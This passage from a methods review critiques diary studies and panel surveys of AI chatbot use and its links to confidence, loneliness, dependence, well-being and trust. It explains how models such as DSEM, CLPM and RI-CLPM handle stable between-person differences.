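The remedy is to treat a person's usual level as unknown and estimate it together with the carryover. The tutorial *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) explains that centring yesterday's score on this estimated level removes Nickell bias. Dynamic structural equation models (DSEMs) do this for several variables at once. Asparouhov, Hamaker and Muthén (2017) set out their general form in *Dynamic Structural Equation Models*. Like the RI-CLPM, a DSEM estimates lagged paths between departures from a person's usual level. In a DSEM, however, the paths are usually the same every day and can differ between people.

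These models require many occasions per person. The software has to make an assumption about the days before the diary began. Asparouhov and colleagues expect this assumption to have a small effect on the estimates when there are fewer than about 20 occasions, and very probably none when there are 30 or more. The process should also be stable, apart from any trends the analyst includes. The occasions should be evenly spaced, or the model should account for the uneven gaps.

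DSEMs use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters. The analyst should run the estimation from several starting points, check that the results agree, and see whether different priors change the conclusion. Mplus fits these models, and *Latent mean centering with brms* shows how to centre on estimated levels in free software. A DSEM does not remove confounding by events that change from day to day, such as deadlines.

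### Trends, weekends and missed prompts

Shared trends, such as the rising closeness and competence ratings in *Tailored to you*, create within-person correlations in diaries too. If two unrelated measures each rise by one SD of their day-to-day noise over 14 days, their within-person correlation will be about 0.09. Adding the day number to the model removes a straight-line trend, but it may also remove part of a real effect that builds steadily.

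Weekends can have a similar effect. Many people use AI less and feel better on Saturdays, so AI use could appear to lower mood. A weekend term in the model removes the average difference between weekends and weekdays, and the analyst can let that term vary between people if some work shifts.

Missed prompts make the intervals between measurements unequal. If someone skips Wednesday and the analyst deletes the row, the model treats Tuesday and Thursday as consecutive days. But with a carryover of 0.3 per day, only 0.09 would remain after two days. It is better to keep an empty row for Wednesday. *I'd Rather Be Alone*, a study of suicidal thinking, prompted 140 people seven times a day at irregular times. To do this with irregular prompts, it placed the answers on a two-hour grid and left gaps where there was no answer.

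Adding empty rows for missed days keeps the timing right, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when people miss some kinds of days more than others. If people skip the diary on their busiest days, the study loses the days when they rely most on AI. Researchers can ask about the missed day's workload in the next questionnaire, or check chat logs to see whether AI use was unusually high that day.

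Nightly questions may change behaviour more than occasional surveys do. To test for this, researchers can start a random half of the sample a week later and compare the newcomers with people in their second week. Because both groups answer on the same dates, the comparison separates the effect of taking part from the effect of news or a model update.

### A diary study of confidence and AI use

*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (Li, Yang and Bao, 2026) reports a study of 260 Chinese design students over 14 teaching days. Each evening, the students rated how much they had used generative AI for design work and how confident they were in doing that work, both on seven-point scales. They completed 3,558 of 3,640 possible questionnaires. Slightly more than half the variance in each measure was within students. The researchers fitted a dynamic structural equation model (DSEM)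 with slopes that could differ between students.

| Relationship between AI use and confidence | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Between students' usual levels | 0.32 |
| Within students, same day | 0.04 |
| Higher use than usual to next-day confidence | 0.043 (0.006 to 0.077) |
| Higher confidence than usual to next-day use | 0.059 (0.023 to 0.095) |

The claim does rest on within-person variation. In the table, students who generally used more AI were clearly more confident, but a given student was hardly more confident on days when she used it more. A day of use one within-person SD above normal also raised the next day's confidence by only roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. Under the model, if a student kept her use that high every day, her confidence would settle only about 0.05 SD above its usual level.

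The DSEM estimated carryover in AI use at 0.198, whereas centring on observed averages would have given about 0.11. The lower limit for the effect of use on confidence is close to zero, and 14 occasions is few enough for prior assumptions to have some influence. The model also had no term for trends, so a project that intensified over the fortnight could have raised both measures slightly. Li and colleagues skipped weekends but treated Friday to Monday as the same lag as Monday to Tuesday.

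The link between AI use and next-day confidence probably varies between students. It was stronger among those who had reported more daily hassles before the diary began. The results tables do not give the standard deviation of the slopes in the original units. If it were 0.10 and the slopes followed a normal distribution, about a third of students would have a negative slope even though the average is positive.

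Du and Yu's student writers relied on AI more after their confidence had fallen, whereas Li and colleagues' design students used it more after their confidence had risen. Both results can be right, because Du and Yu measured delegation over months, while Li and colleagues measured use over days, including use for inspiration and for comparing ideas. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scale does not separate critical use from copying. A student may also report high confidence because she expects AI to help her finish her work, even if she has not become a better designer.

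### Other studies that compare a person's own days or choices

*Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) used daily diaries to follow 173 employees in the United States for 10 days. On days with more AI-supported work, they were more likely to see that work as a challenge, which was associated with more innovative behaviour. They also tended to see it as a hindrance, which was associated with anxiety about being replaced and cynicism towards their employer. These are within-person comparisons, but the amount of AI-supported work was not randomised. An urgent project could increase both AI use and anxiety, even if AI use had no effect on anxiety.

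*Exploring predictors of AI chatbot usage intensity among students* (Kleine, Schaffernak and Lermer, 2025) examines within-person and between-person relationships using the technology acceptance model, a theory that people adopt technology they find useful and easy to use. The study's outcome is intensity of use, so even a strong within-person result would help explain why students use chatbots, not how chatbots change their beliefs.

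In *When Do Students Seek AI Help?*, 398 undergraduates each answered 30 quiz questions and could consult an AI chatbot or rely on AI entirely. About half the variance in AI use was within students, who turned to AI mainly when they felt they knew little about the topic. Knowledge of the topic is therefore a likely confounder in any diary study of AI use and confidence.

*Psychology students' use of ChatGPT*, a preregistered plan, would test the hypotheses that using ChatGPT is associated with more information overload on the same day and the next. It specifies centring on each person's average. The target of 120 participants comes from a simulation with five days per person, which would allow only four next-day comparisons each. The simulation used only 40 artificial datasets per sample size, so an estimated power of 80 percent would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

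In a small experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* had 52 people chat with ChatGPT for five days and keep a journal for another five, in random order. Comparing each person's two periods gives a within-person estimate with much better protection from confounding than an ordinary diary study. But participants answered the survey only on the last day of each period, so the study cannot show how their attitudes changed from day to day. For those who chatted first, the effects may also have lasted into the journaling period.

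### Frequent data with other comparisons

Some studies collect data often but base their main claims on comparisons between people. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited people who already used AI companions and had them talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. The sample fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the last. Each week, people who attributed more agency to the chatbot felt a stronger social bond with it, engaged with it more and reported more attachment and dependence. The researchers analysed each week separately, so these results compare different people and do not show that a rise in one person's engagement preceded a rise in that person's dependence.

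Hwang and colleagues also report that ratings of the new chatbot converged on people's ratings of their own companions from the third week. This claim is about change over time, but it rests on average ratings, and every participant was supposed to have one session a week. The averages look more like a dip in the second week than a growing bond. On a seven-point scale, attachment to the new chatbot was 0.30 points below attachment to people's own companions in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. The researchers predict full convergence for most measures after five to eight sessions, but this prediction extends a quadratic curve beyond the data, and such a curve keeps rising once it has turned upwards.

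Studies that record use daily can still compare different people rather than track change within each person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial and relates people's final scores to their daily minutes of use, adjusting for their first scores. Its result for heavy use therefore compares heavy users with light users. The paper also reports that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the season could explain these changes.

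beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* includes the abstract of another experiment, which tested whether daily contact with a chatbot or a human peer reduces loneliness. Metko's newsletter summary of what appears to be the same study describes 14 days of tasks and short surveys, with a third group writing in a journal. Loneliness fell only in the group with human peers. That finding is based on how each group changed between surveys taken before and after the study, not on comparisons between a participant's days of heavier and lighter chatbot use.

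Many studies of AI use also collect diaries for qualitative research. For *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), 20 newcomers to a social platform populated by AI agents recorded their experiences every day for a week. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) made an entry each time they used an AI model over four days, noting why they chose it and how they felt. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) used a week-long diary but deliberately did not request daily entries, instead asking people to look back on important moments from any point in their relationship with an AI companion. These accounts can suggest which events a larger diary study should ask about, such as an AI companion failing to respond as expected, but they do not estimate a within-person effect.

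## What panel surveys of AI users have found

Most observational panels of AI users measure loneliness, well-being or attitudes to AI. Several cannot separate stable differences between people from change within each person, because they have only two waves or use a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM).

### Loneliness

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally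 isolated they had felt over the same period. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent reported some social use.

People who felt more isolated in one wave tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that both effects were small and similar in size. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

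Neither the abstract nor Folk's comments include the name of the statistical model or any coefficients. Readers cannot infer the model from the wording, because researchers who fit a CLPM also write that "increased" use predicted "increased" loneliness. With four waves, Folk and Dunn had enough data for an RI-CLPM. If they used a CLPM instead, the result could come entirely from people who are always lonely and always heavy users, a possibility that an RI-CLPM would rule out.

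In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that isolation changed but connection did not because social connection is part of a more stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would not reshape. This is plausible, but a significant effect on isolation and a nonsignificant effect on connection do not show that the two effects differ. Researchers would have to test the difference directly.

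Measurement error could also produce the pattern, because Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect, that true isolation and use have a correlation of 0.15, and that 60 percent of any difference in isolation carries forward to the next survey. If the analysis adjusts for the earlier answer but ignores the error in it, the formula from the section on measurement gives a false effect of 0.04 SD for a question with a reliability of 0.6, and 0.01 SD for a scale with a reliability of 0.9. In a panel of this size, an effect of 0.04 SD could well be statistically significant, while one of 0.01 SD would not be.

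Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, such as moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent. People felt less connected after a breakup, but none of these events predicted more chatbot use, which is some evidence that the events did not confound the result. Depression or a slow loss of contact with friends could still have confounded it. Folk warned against calling the result a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

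Some descriptions of the study overstate its evidence. The Association for Psychological Science wrote that chatbot use "led to" more isolation, whereas the abstract describes the analyses as exploratory and urges caution. Folk (2025) suggests in his dissertation, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection*, that AI companions may be like junk food, satisfying people briefly but reducing their long-term social fulfilment. Short studies in which chatbots relieve loneliness do not contradict this, because chatbot use could reduce loneliness immediately but increase it four months later.

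Hu (2026) obtained a partly different result in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*. Hu surveyed chatbot users at four Chinese colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart, and analysed the 1,200 who answered every time. The exposure was how supported students felt by chatbots, rather than how often they used them. Students who felt more supported in the second wave were less lonely in the third, mainly if they also had strong support from family and friends. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

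Hu tried an RI-CLPM, but it did not converge, so these results come from a CLPM. The first version fitted poorly, and Hu improved it by adding paths from the first wave directly to the third. Stable differences between people would cause this kind of poor fit, and the extra paths only partly account for them. Hu also recruited whole classes without recording who was in which class. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so the standard errors are probably too small.

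The figures for depression, which Hu used as a control variable, need checking too. The average score barely changed, from 12.39 in the second wave to 12.45 in the third, and the spread was similar. Yet Hu reports that the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0 to 72.9 percent.

### Companion use and well-being

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They measured well-being and three aspects of chatbot use: how much it was part of daily life (intensity), how much people used it for companionship, and how much they disclosed. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

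Intensity in the first survey predicted intensity a year later (0.43 SD per SD). It also predicted more companionship use (0.32) and more disclosure (0.28). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as different kinds of engagement reinforcing one another. Stable differences between people would produce the same pattern, because someone generally drawn to chatbots will tend to score high on all three measures in both surveys.

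The researchers split the association between earlier intensity of chatbot use and well-being into two parts. The part that ran through later intensity was −0.03 (p = 0.025), and the rest was also −0.03 (p = 0.51). The total is about −0.06, roughly the cross-lagged effect that a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) would give. Stable differences between people could account for all of it. If half the variance in each measure is stable and 30 percent of any temporary departure carries over to the next wave, a correlation of −0.33 between the stable parts would produce the same −0.06 even if chatbot use had no effect.

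*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses a different kind of longitudinal evidence, Reddit posts. It compares changes in the language of people who began using AI companions with changes in the language of similar people. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes constant differences between the groups and changes that affect both equally. Users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They expressed more grief too, which points to a possible confounder, since a bereavement could lead someone both to try an AI companion and to write about grief and loneliness.

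### Dependence

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, about AI dependence and mental health in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. They measured dependence with five items adapted from smartphone addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to spend less time on AI. The share of students they classified as dependent rose from 17 to 24 percent.

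| Earlier measure | Later measure | CLPM estimate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | < 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | < 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

The researchers concluded that poor mental health leads to dependence but not the reverse, and that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. Two waves of data cannot support either conclusion. Suppose that depression and dependence do not affect each other, and stable differences between people make up 60 percent of the variance in depression but 20 percent in dependence. If the stable parts have a correlation of 0.5 and 30 percent of any temporary departure from a person's stable level carries over to the next wave, a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) will still estimate an effect of 0.10 for depression on later dependence and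 0.05 for the reverse.

The first of these false effects matches the published estimate. The second is larger than the published 0.018, but a small real benefit of relying on AI could cancel most of it. A small real harm is also possible if the stable differences are weaker than in this example. Two waves of data are not enough to distinguish these cases.

A two-wave CLPM always fits two variables exactly, so the six degrees of freedom in Huang and colleagues' test must come from how they included age, gender and family status. The model's good fit is therefore not evidence that it correctly describes how the two variables affect each other.

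The questionnaire has two further problems. First, one dependence item asks whether students feel anxious and upset when they cannot use AI, so a generally anxious student may score higher on both dependence and anxiety. Second, the published definition of AI mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, neither of which existed in spring 2022. If the survey dates are right, students cannot have read that wording in the first wave and probably had voice assistants in mind. If the researchers added the chatbots between waves, the broader definition may explain part of the rise in dependence.

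A delay between surveys helps even less if the first survey doesn't measure the outcome. In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, Kong, Dong and colleagues used a two-wave survey of 452 students to study whether people who get less enjoyment from thinking are more prone to problematic AI use. This design measures the supposed cause before the supposed effect, but unless it measures problematic use both times, researchers cannot tell whether the problem began before or after the first survey.

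### Trust and attitudes

Two panel surveys of trust in AI and attitudes toward it show how much the results depend on the choice of statistical model. Chatbot use is not the main exposure in either survey.

In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) to three waves of data from US employees in various industries. They distinguished calculative trust, based on weighing benefits and costs, from cognitive trust, based on how capable and reliable AI seems, and affective trust, which is more emotional. Calculative trust predicted later cognitive trust, which predicted later affective trust, and both links also appeared in reverse. The researchers interpret the results as support for a theory in which trust develops from one form to the next.

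Three stable traits could produce this chain even if no form of trust affects any other. Suppose that half the variance in each form of trust is stable and that 30 percent of any temporary departure carries over to the next wave. Suppose also that the stable part of cognitive trust correlates at 0.7 with the stable parts of calculative and affective trust, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. A CLPM with all three forms of trust will then show effects of 0.13 in both directions between calculative and cognitive trust, and the same between cognitive and affective trust, but only 0.04 between calculative and affective trust. This pattern looks like a chain running through cognitive trust. Yamamoto and colleagues have three waves of data, so they could check for this by refitting the model with random intercepts.

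Calculative trust, which rests on weighing benefits and drawbacks, also predicted later critical thinking about AI, while the other two forms of trust did not. If this reflects a change within people, such weighing might protect users from accepting a chatbot's wrong answers. It may instead mean that people who habitually weigh benefits and drawbacks also habitually think critically.

For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves and fitted within-between models. People who usually had more political trust, especially in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. Koivula and colleagues report this as a difference between people. It does not show that someone whose trust in the EU grows will come to like AI more, or that using AI changes anyone's political trust.

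The result is still useful for studies of chatbot influence because, if political trust also makes people more likely to use chatbots, it is a confounder that most of the panels here did not measure. The Tübingen panel from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien is better suited to testing whether use changes trust, because it recorded both in six waves. Researchers could fit an RI-CLPM or a dynamic panel model to its published data, as long as they allow for the missing trust scores of people who stopped using AI.

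### Kinds of use and kinds of user

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a Japanese study of 3,533 adults, compared purposes of use over six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier and had lower well-being. But the longitudinal analysis, a latent change model, did not show that these uses lowered well-being through loneliness. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. Prior differences between people are at least as good an explanation, because lonely people may ask chatbots for advice more often.

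The longitudinal analysis linked using AI for programming with falling well-being. The link may be real, but the study examined seven kinds of use. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be about 30 percent. Job pressure could also increase programming use and lower well-being in the same months.

In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year to track who uses AI, rather than how it affects its users. Men, younger adults, Democratic-leaning people, and people with more education, income, cognitive ability, internet skills or openness to experience were more likely to use language models. Many of these gaps seemed to be widening.

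Researchers can use these findings to decide which traits to measure before studying effects. The widening gaps in use between education levels also suggest that education's effect on use changes over time. The RI-CLPM assumes that this effect is constant, so an analyst should let it differ between waves.

### Within-person models in education

Education researchers have applied the RI-CLPM to AI use, mostly to study learning. *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy and music learning engagement* uses three waves of student data. Stable differences between students made up 38 percent of the variance in how much they engaged with AI feedback and 47 percent of the variance in their skill at using feedback. The stable parts of these two measures correlated at 0.43.

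Given these figures, a CLPM could be quite misleading for a real measure of AI use. If 30 percent of any temporary departure from a person's usual level carried over to the next wave, the model would give a false effect of about 0.07 from engagement with AI feedback to later skill at using feedback, which is a medium effect by Orth and colleagues' benchmarks. *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement* also uses three waves and random intercepts, but its outcome is how actively students take part in their learning. Of the panels here, only Du and Yu's study of student writers applies a random-intercept model to a belief that AI use might change, which is confidence in one's own writing.

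### Political and factual beliefs

Very few panels track political opinions or factual beliefs as possible effects of everyday chatbot use, and none of those above does. Such use is now common. In a March 2026 poll cited by Carnegie Endowment (2026), 46 percent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39 percent had used it to understand politics.

Politics may also influence AI use. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of US workers and found that Democrats persistently reported more AI use at work than Republicans. A study of how AI use affects political beliefs would have to account for this gap. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI fell among Democrats, so analysts who ignored party could mistake that fall for an effect of using AI more.

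The closest studies to a panel survey of AI users' beliefs are randomised experiments. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-generated warnings about election misinformation, presented as articles or chatbot conversations, changed belief in false election claims. They surveyed 5,432 registered US voters shortly before the November 2024 election and 4,385 about a week after it. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment that assigned people to investigate two political topics with a chatbot or an internet search, and used two other topics for comparison. Neither experiment followed beliefs over months of everyday AI use.

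Existing election panels could begin to fill this gap by adding a few questions about AI. They already measure party, interest in politics and opinions in every wave, often starting before respondents used chatbots. Researchers would need to ask which topics people had discussed with AI, since someone who uses it only for recipes has not been exposed to what it says about politics.

### The panels compared

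The last column shows whether each study can separate change within people from stable differences between them. Even in studies that can, confounders that change over time may remain.

| Study | People | Waves and interval | Model | Main result | Separates stable levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults in four countries | 4, every 4 months | Not named in the abstract | Social use and isolation each predict the other; both effects small | Possible with four waves, depending on the model |
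| Hu | 1,200 Chinese students | 3, every 8 weeks | CLPM with extra paths | Feeling supported by AI predicts less loneliness but more social anxiety | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, then 439 Character.AI users | 2, about 12 months apart | Path model | Intensity to later well-being: about −0.06 | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 Chinese adolescents | 2, spring and autumn | CLPM | Depression to later dependence: 0.10; reverse: 0.02 | No |
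| Yamamoto and colleagues | US employees | 3 | CLPM | Forms of trust predict one another | No |
| Koivula and colleagues | 8,806 people in six European countries | 3 | Within-between | People with more political trust view AI more favourably | Yes, but this result compares people |
| Japanese cohort | 3,533 adults | Over 6 months | Latent change | Programming linked to falling well-being | Largely, by analysing changes |
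| Angrisani and colleagues | 12,224 US residents | 2, over a year | Comparison of groups | Gaps in use persist or widen | Not its purpose |
| Du and Yu | 387 Chinese students | 4, 9 or 21 weeks apart | RI-CLPM | Confidence to later reliance: −0.28; reverse: −0.09, not significant | Yes, if stable traits shift scores by a constant |

### A checklist applied to one study

Zhang and colleagues propose that using AI companions lowers well-being by replacing time with other people. Their study is a useful test case because it has a long follow-up, a clear theory and a detailed account of its methods.

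1. **What comparison does the claim concern?** The claim implies a contrast between keeping up heavy companion use for a year and using companions less. The model instead relates differences in engagement scores to well-being, so it does not say how much less use would help, or for how long.

2. **Did the researchers measure the exposure in the same way each time?** They did for some measures. For companionship, the first survey asked people to choose one main purpose, while the second asked them to rate several. The researchers also classified people's own descriptions of their chatbot relationships in both surveys, which gives a more comparable measure.

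3. **Does the supposed cause come first?** Not for the main explanation. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being together. People may have felt worse first, then withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot.

4. **Does the analysis remove stable differences?** It adjusts for earlier well-being and earlier chatbot use, but two waves cannot reveal people's usual levels. The study measured time with others only once, so the analysis cannot even adjust for how sociable people were a year before.

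5. **Could something that changed explain the result?** Low mood at the time of the second survey could. The link between time with others and well-being was about 0.14. A mood measure unrelated to the other predictors would need a correlation of only about 0.37 with each to explain it. The well-being scale itself asks whether people feel good most of the time, so a correlation that strong is likely.

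6. **Who dropped out?** The second survey is missing 63 percent of the original participants, nearly all because they had left the recruitment platform. People with heavier use or higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. The researchers included both in a Heckman correction, along with the number of earlier tasks people had completed on the platform. This is a sensible approach, but it cannot correct for an unrecorded change, such as a new job, that made people leave.

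7. **How large is the effect?** People one SD higher in later intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with others, which the model links to about 0.02 SD lower well-being. On a question with an SD of 1.7 points, that is about 0.04 points. An effect this small could still matter across millions of users, but modest confounding could also create it.

8. **Do the conclusions match the design?** The data show that heavier companion users spent less time with others and had lower well-being, even after adjustment for their earlier well-being. They do not show that one led to the next. A third wave, with time spent with others measured every time, would allow the researchers to remove stable levels and check whether a fall in social contact comes before a fall in well-being.
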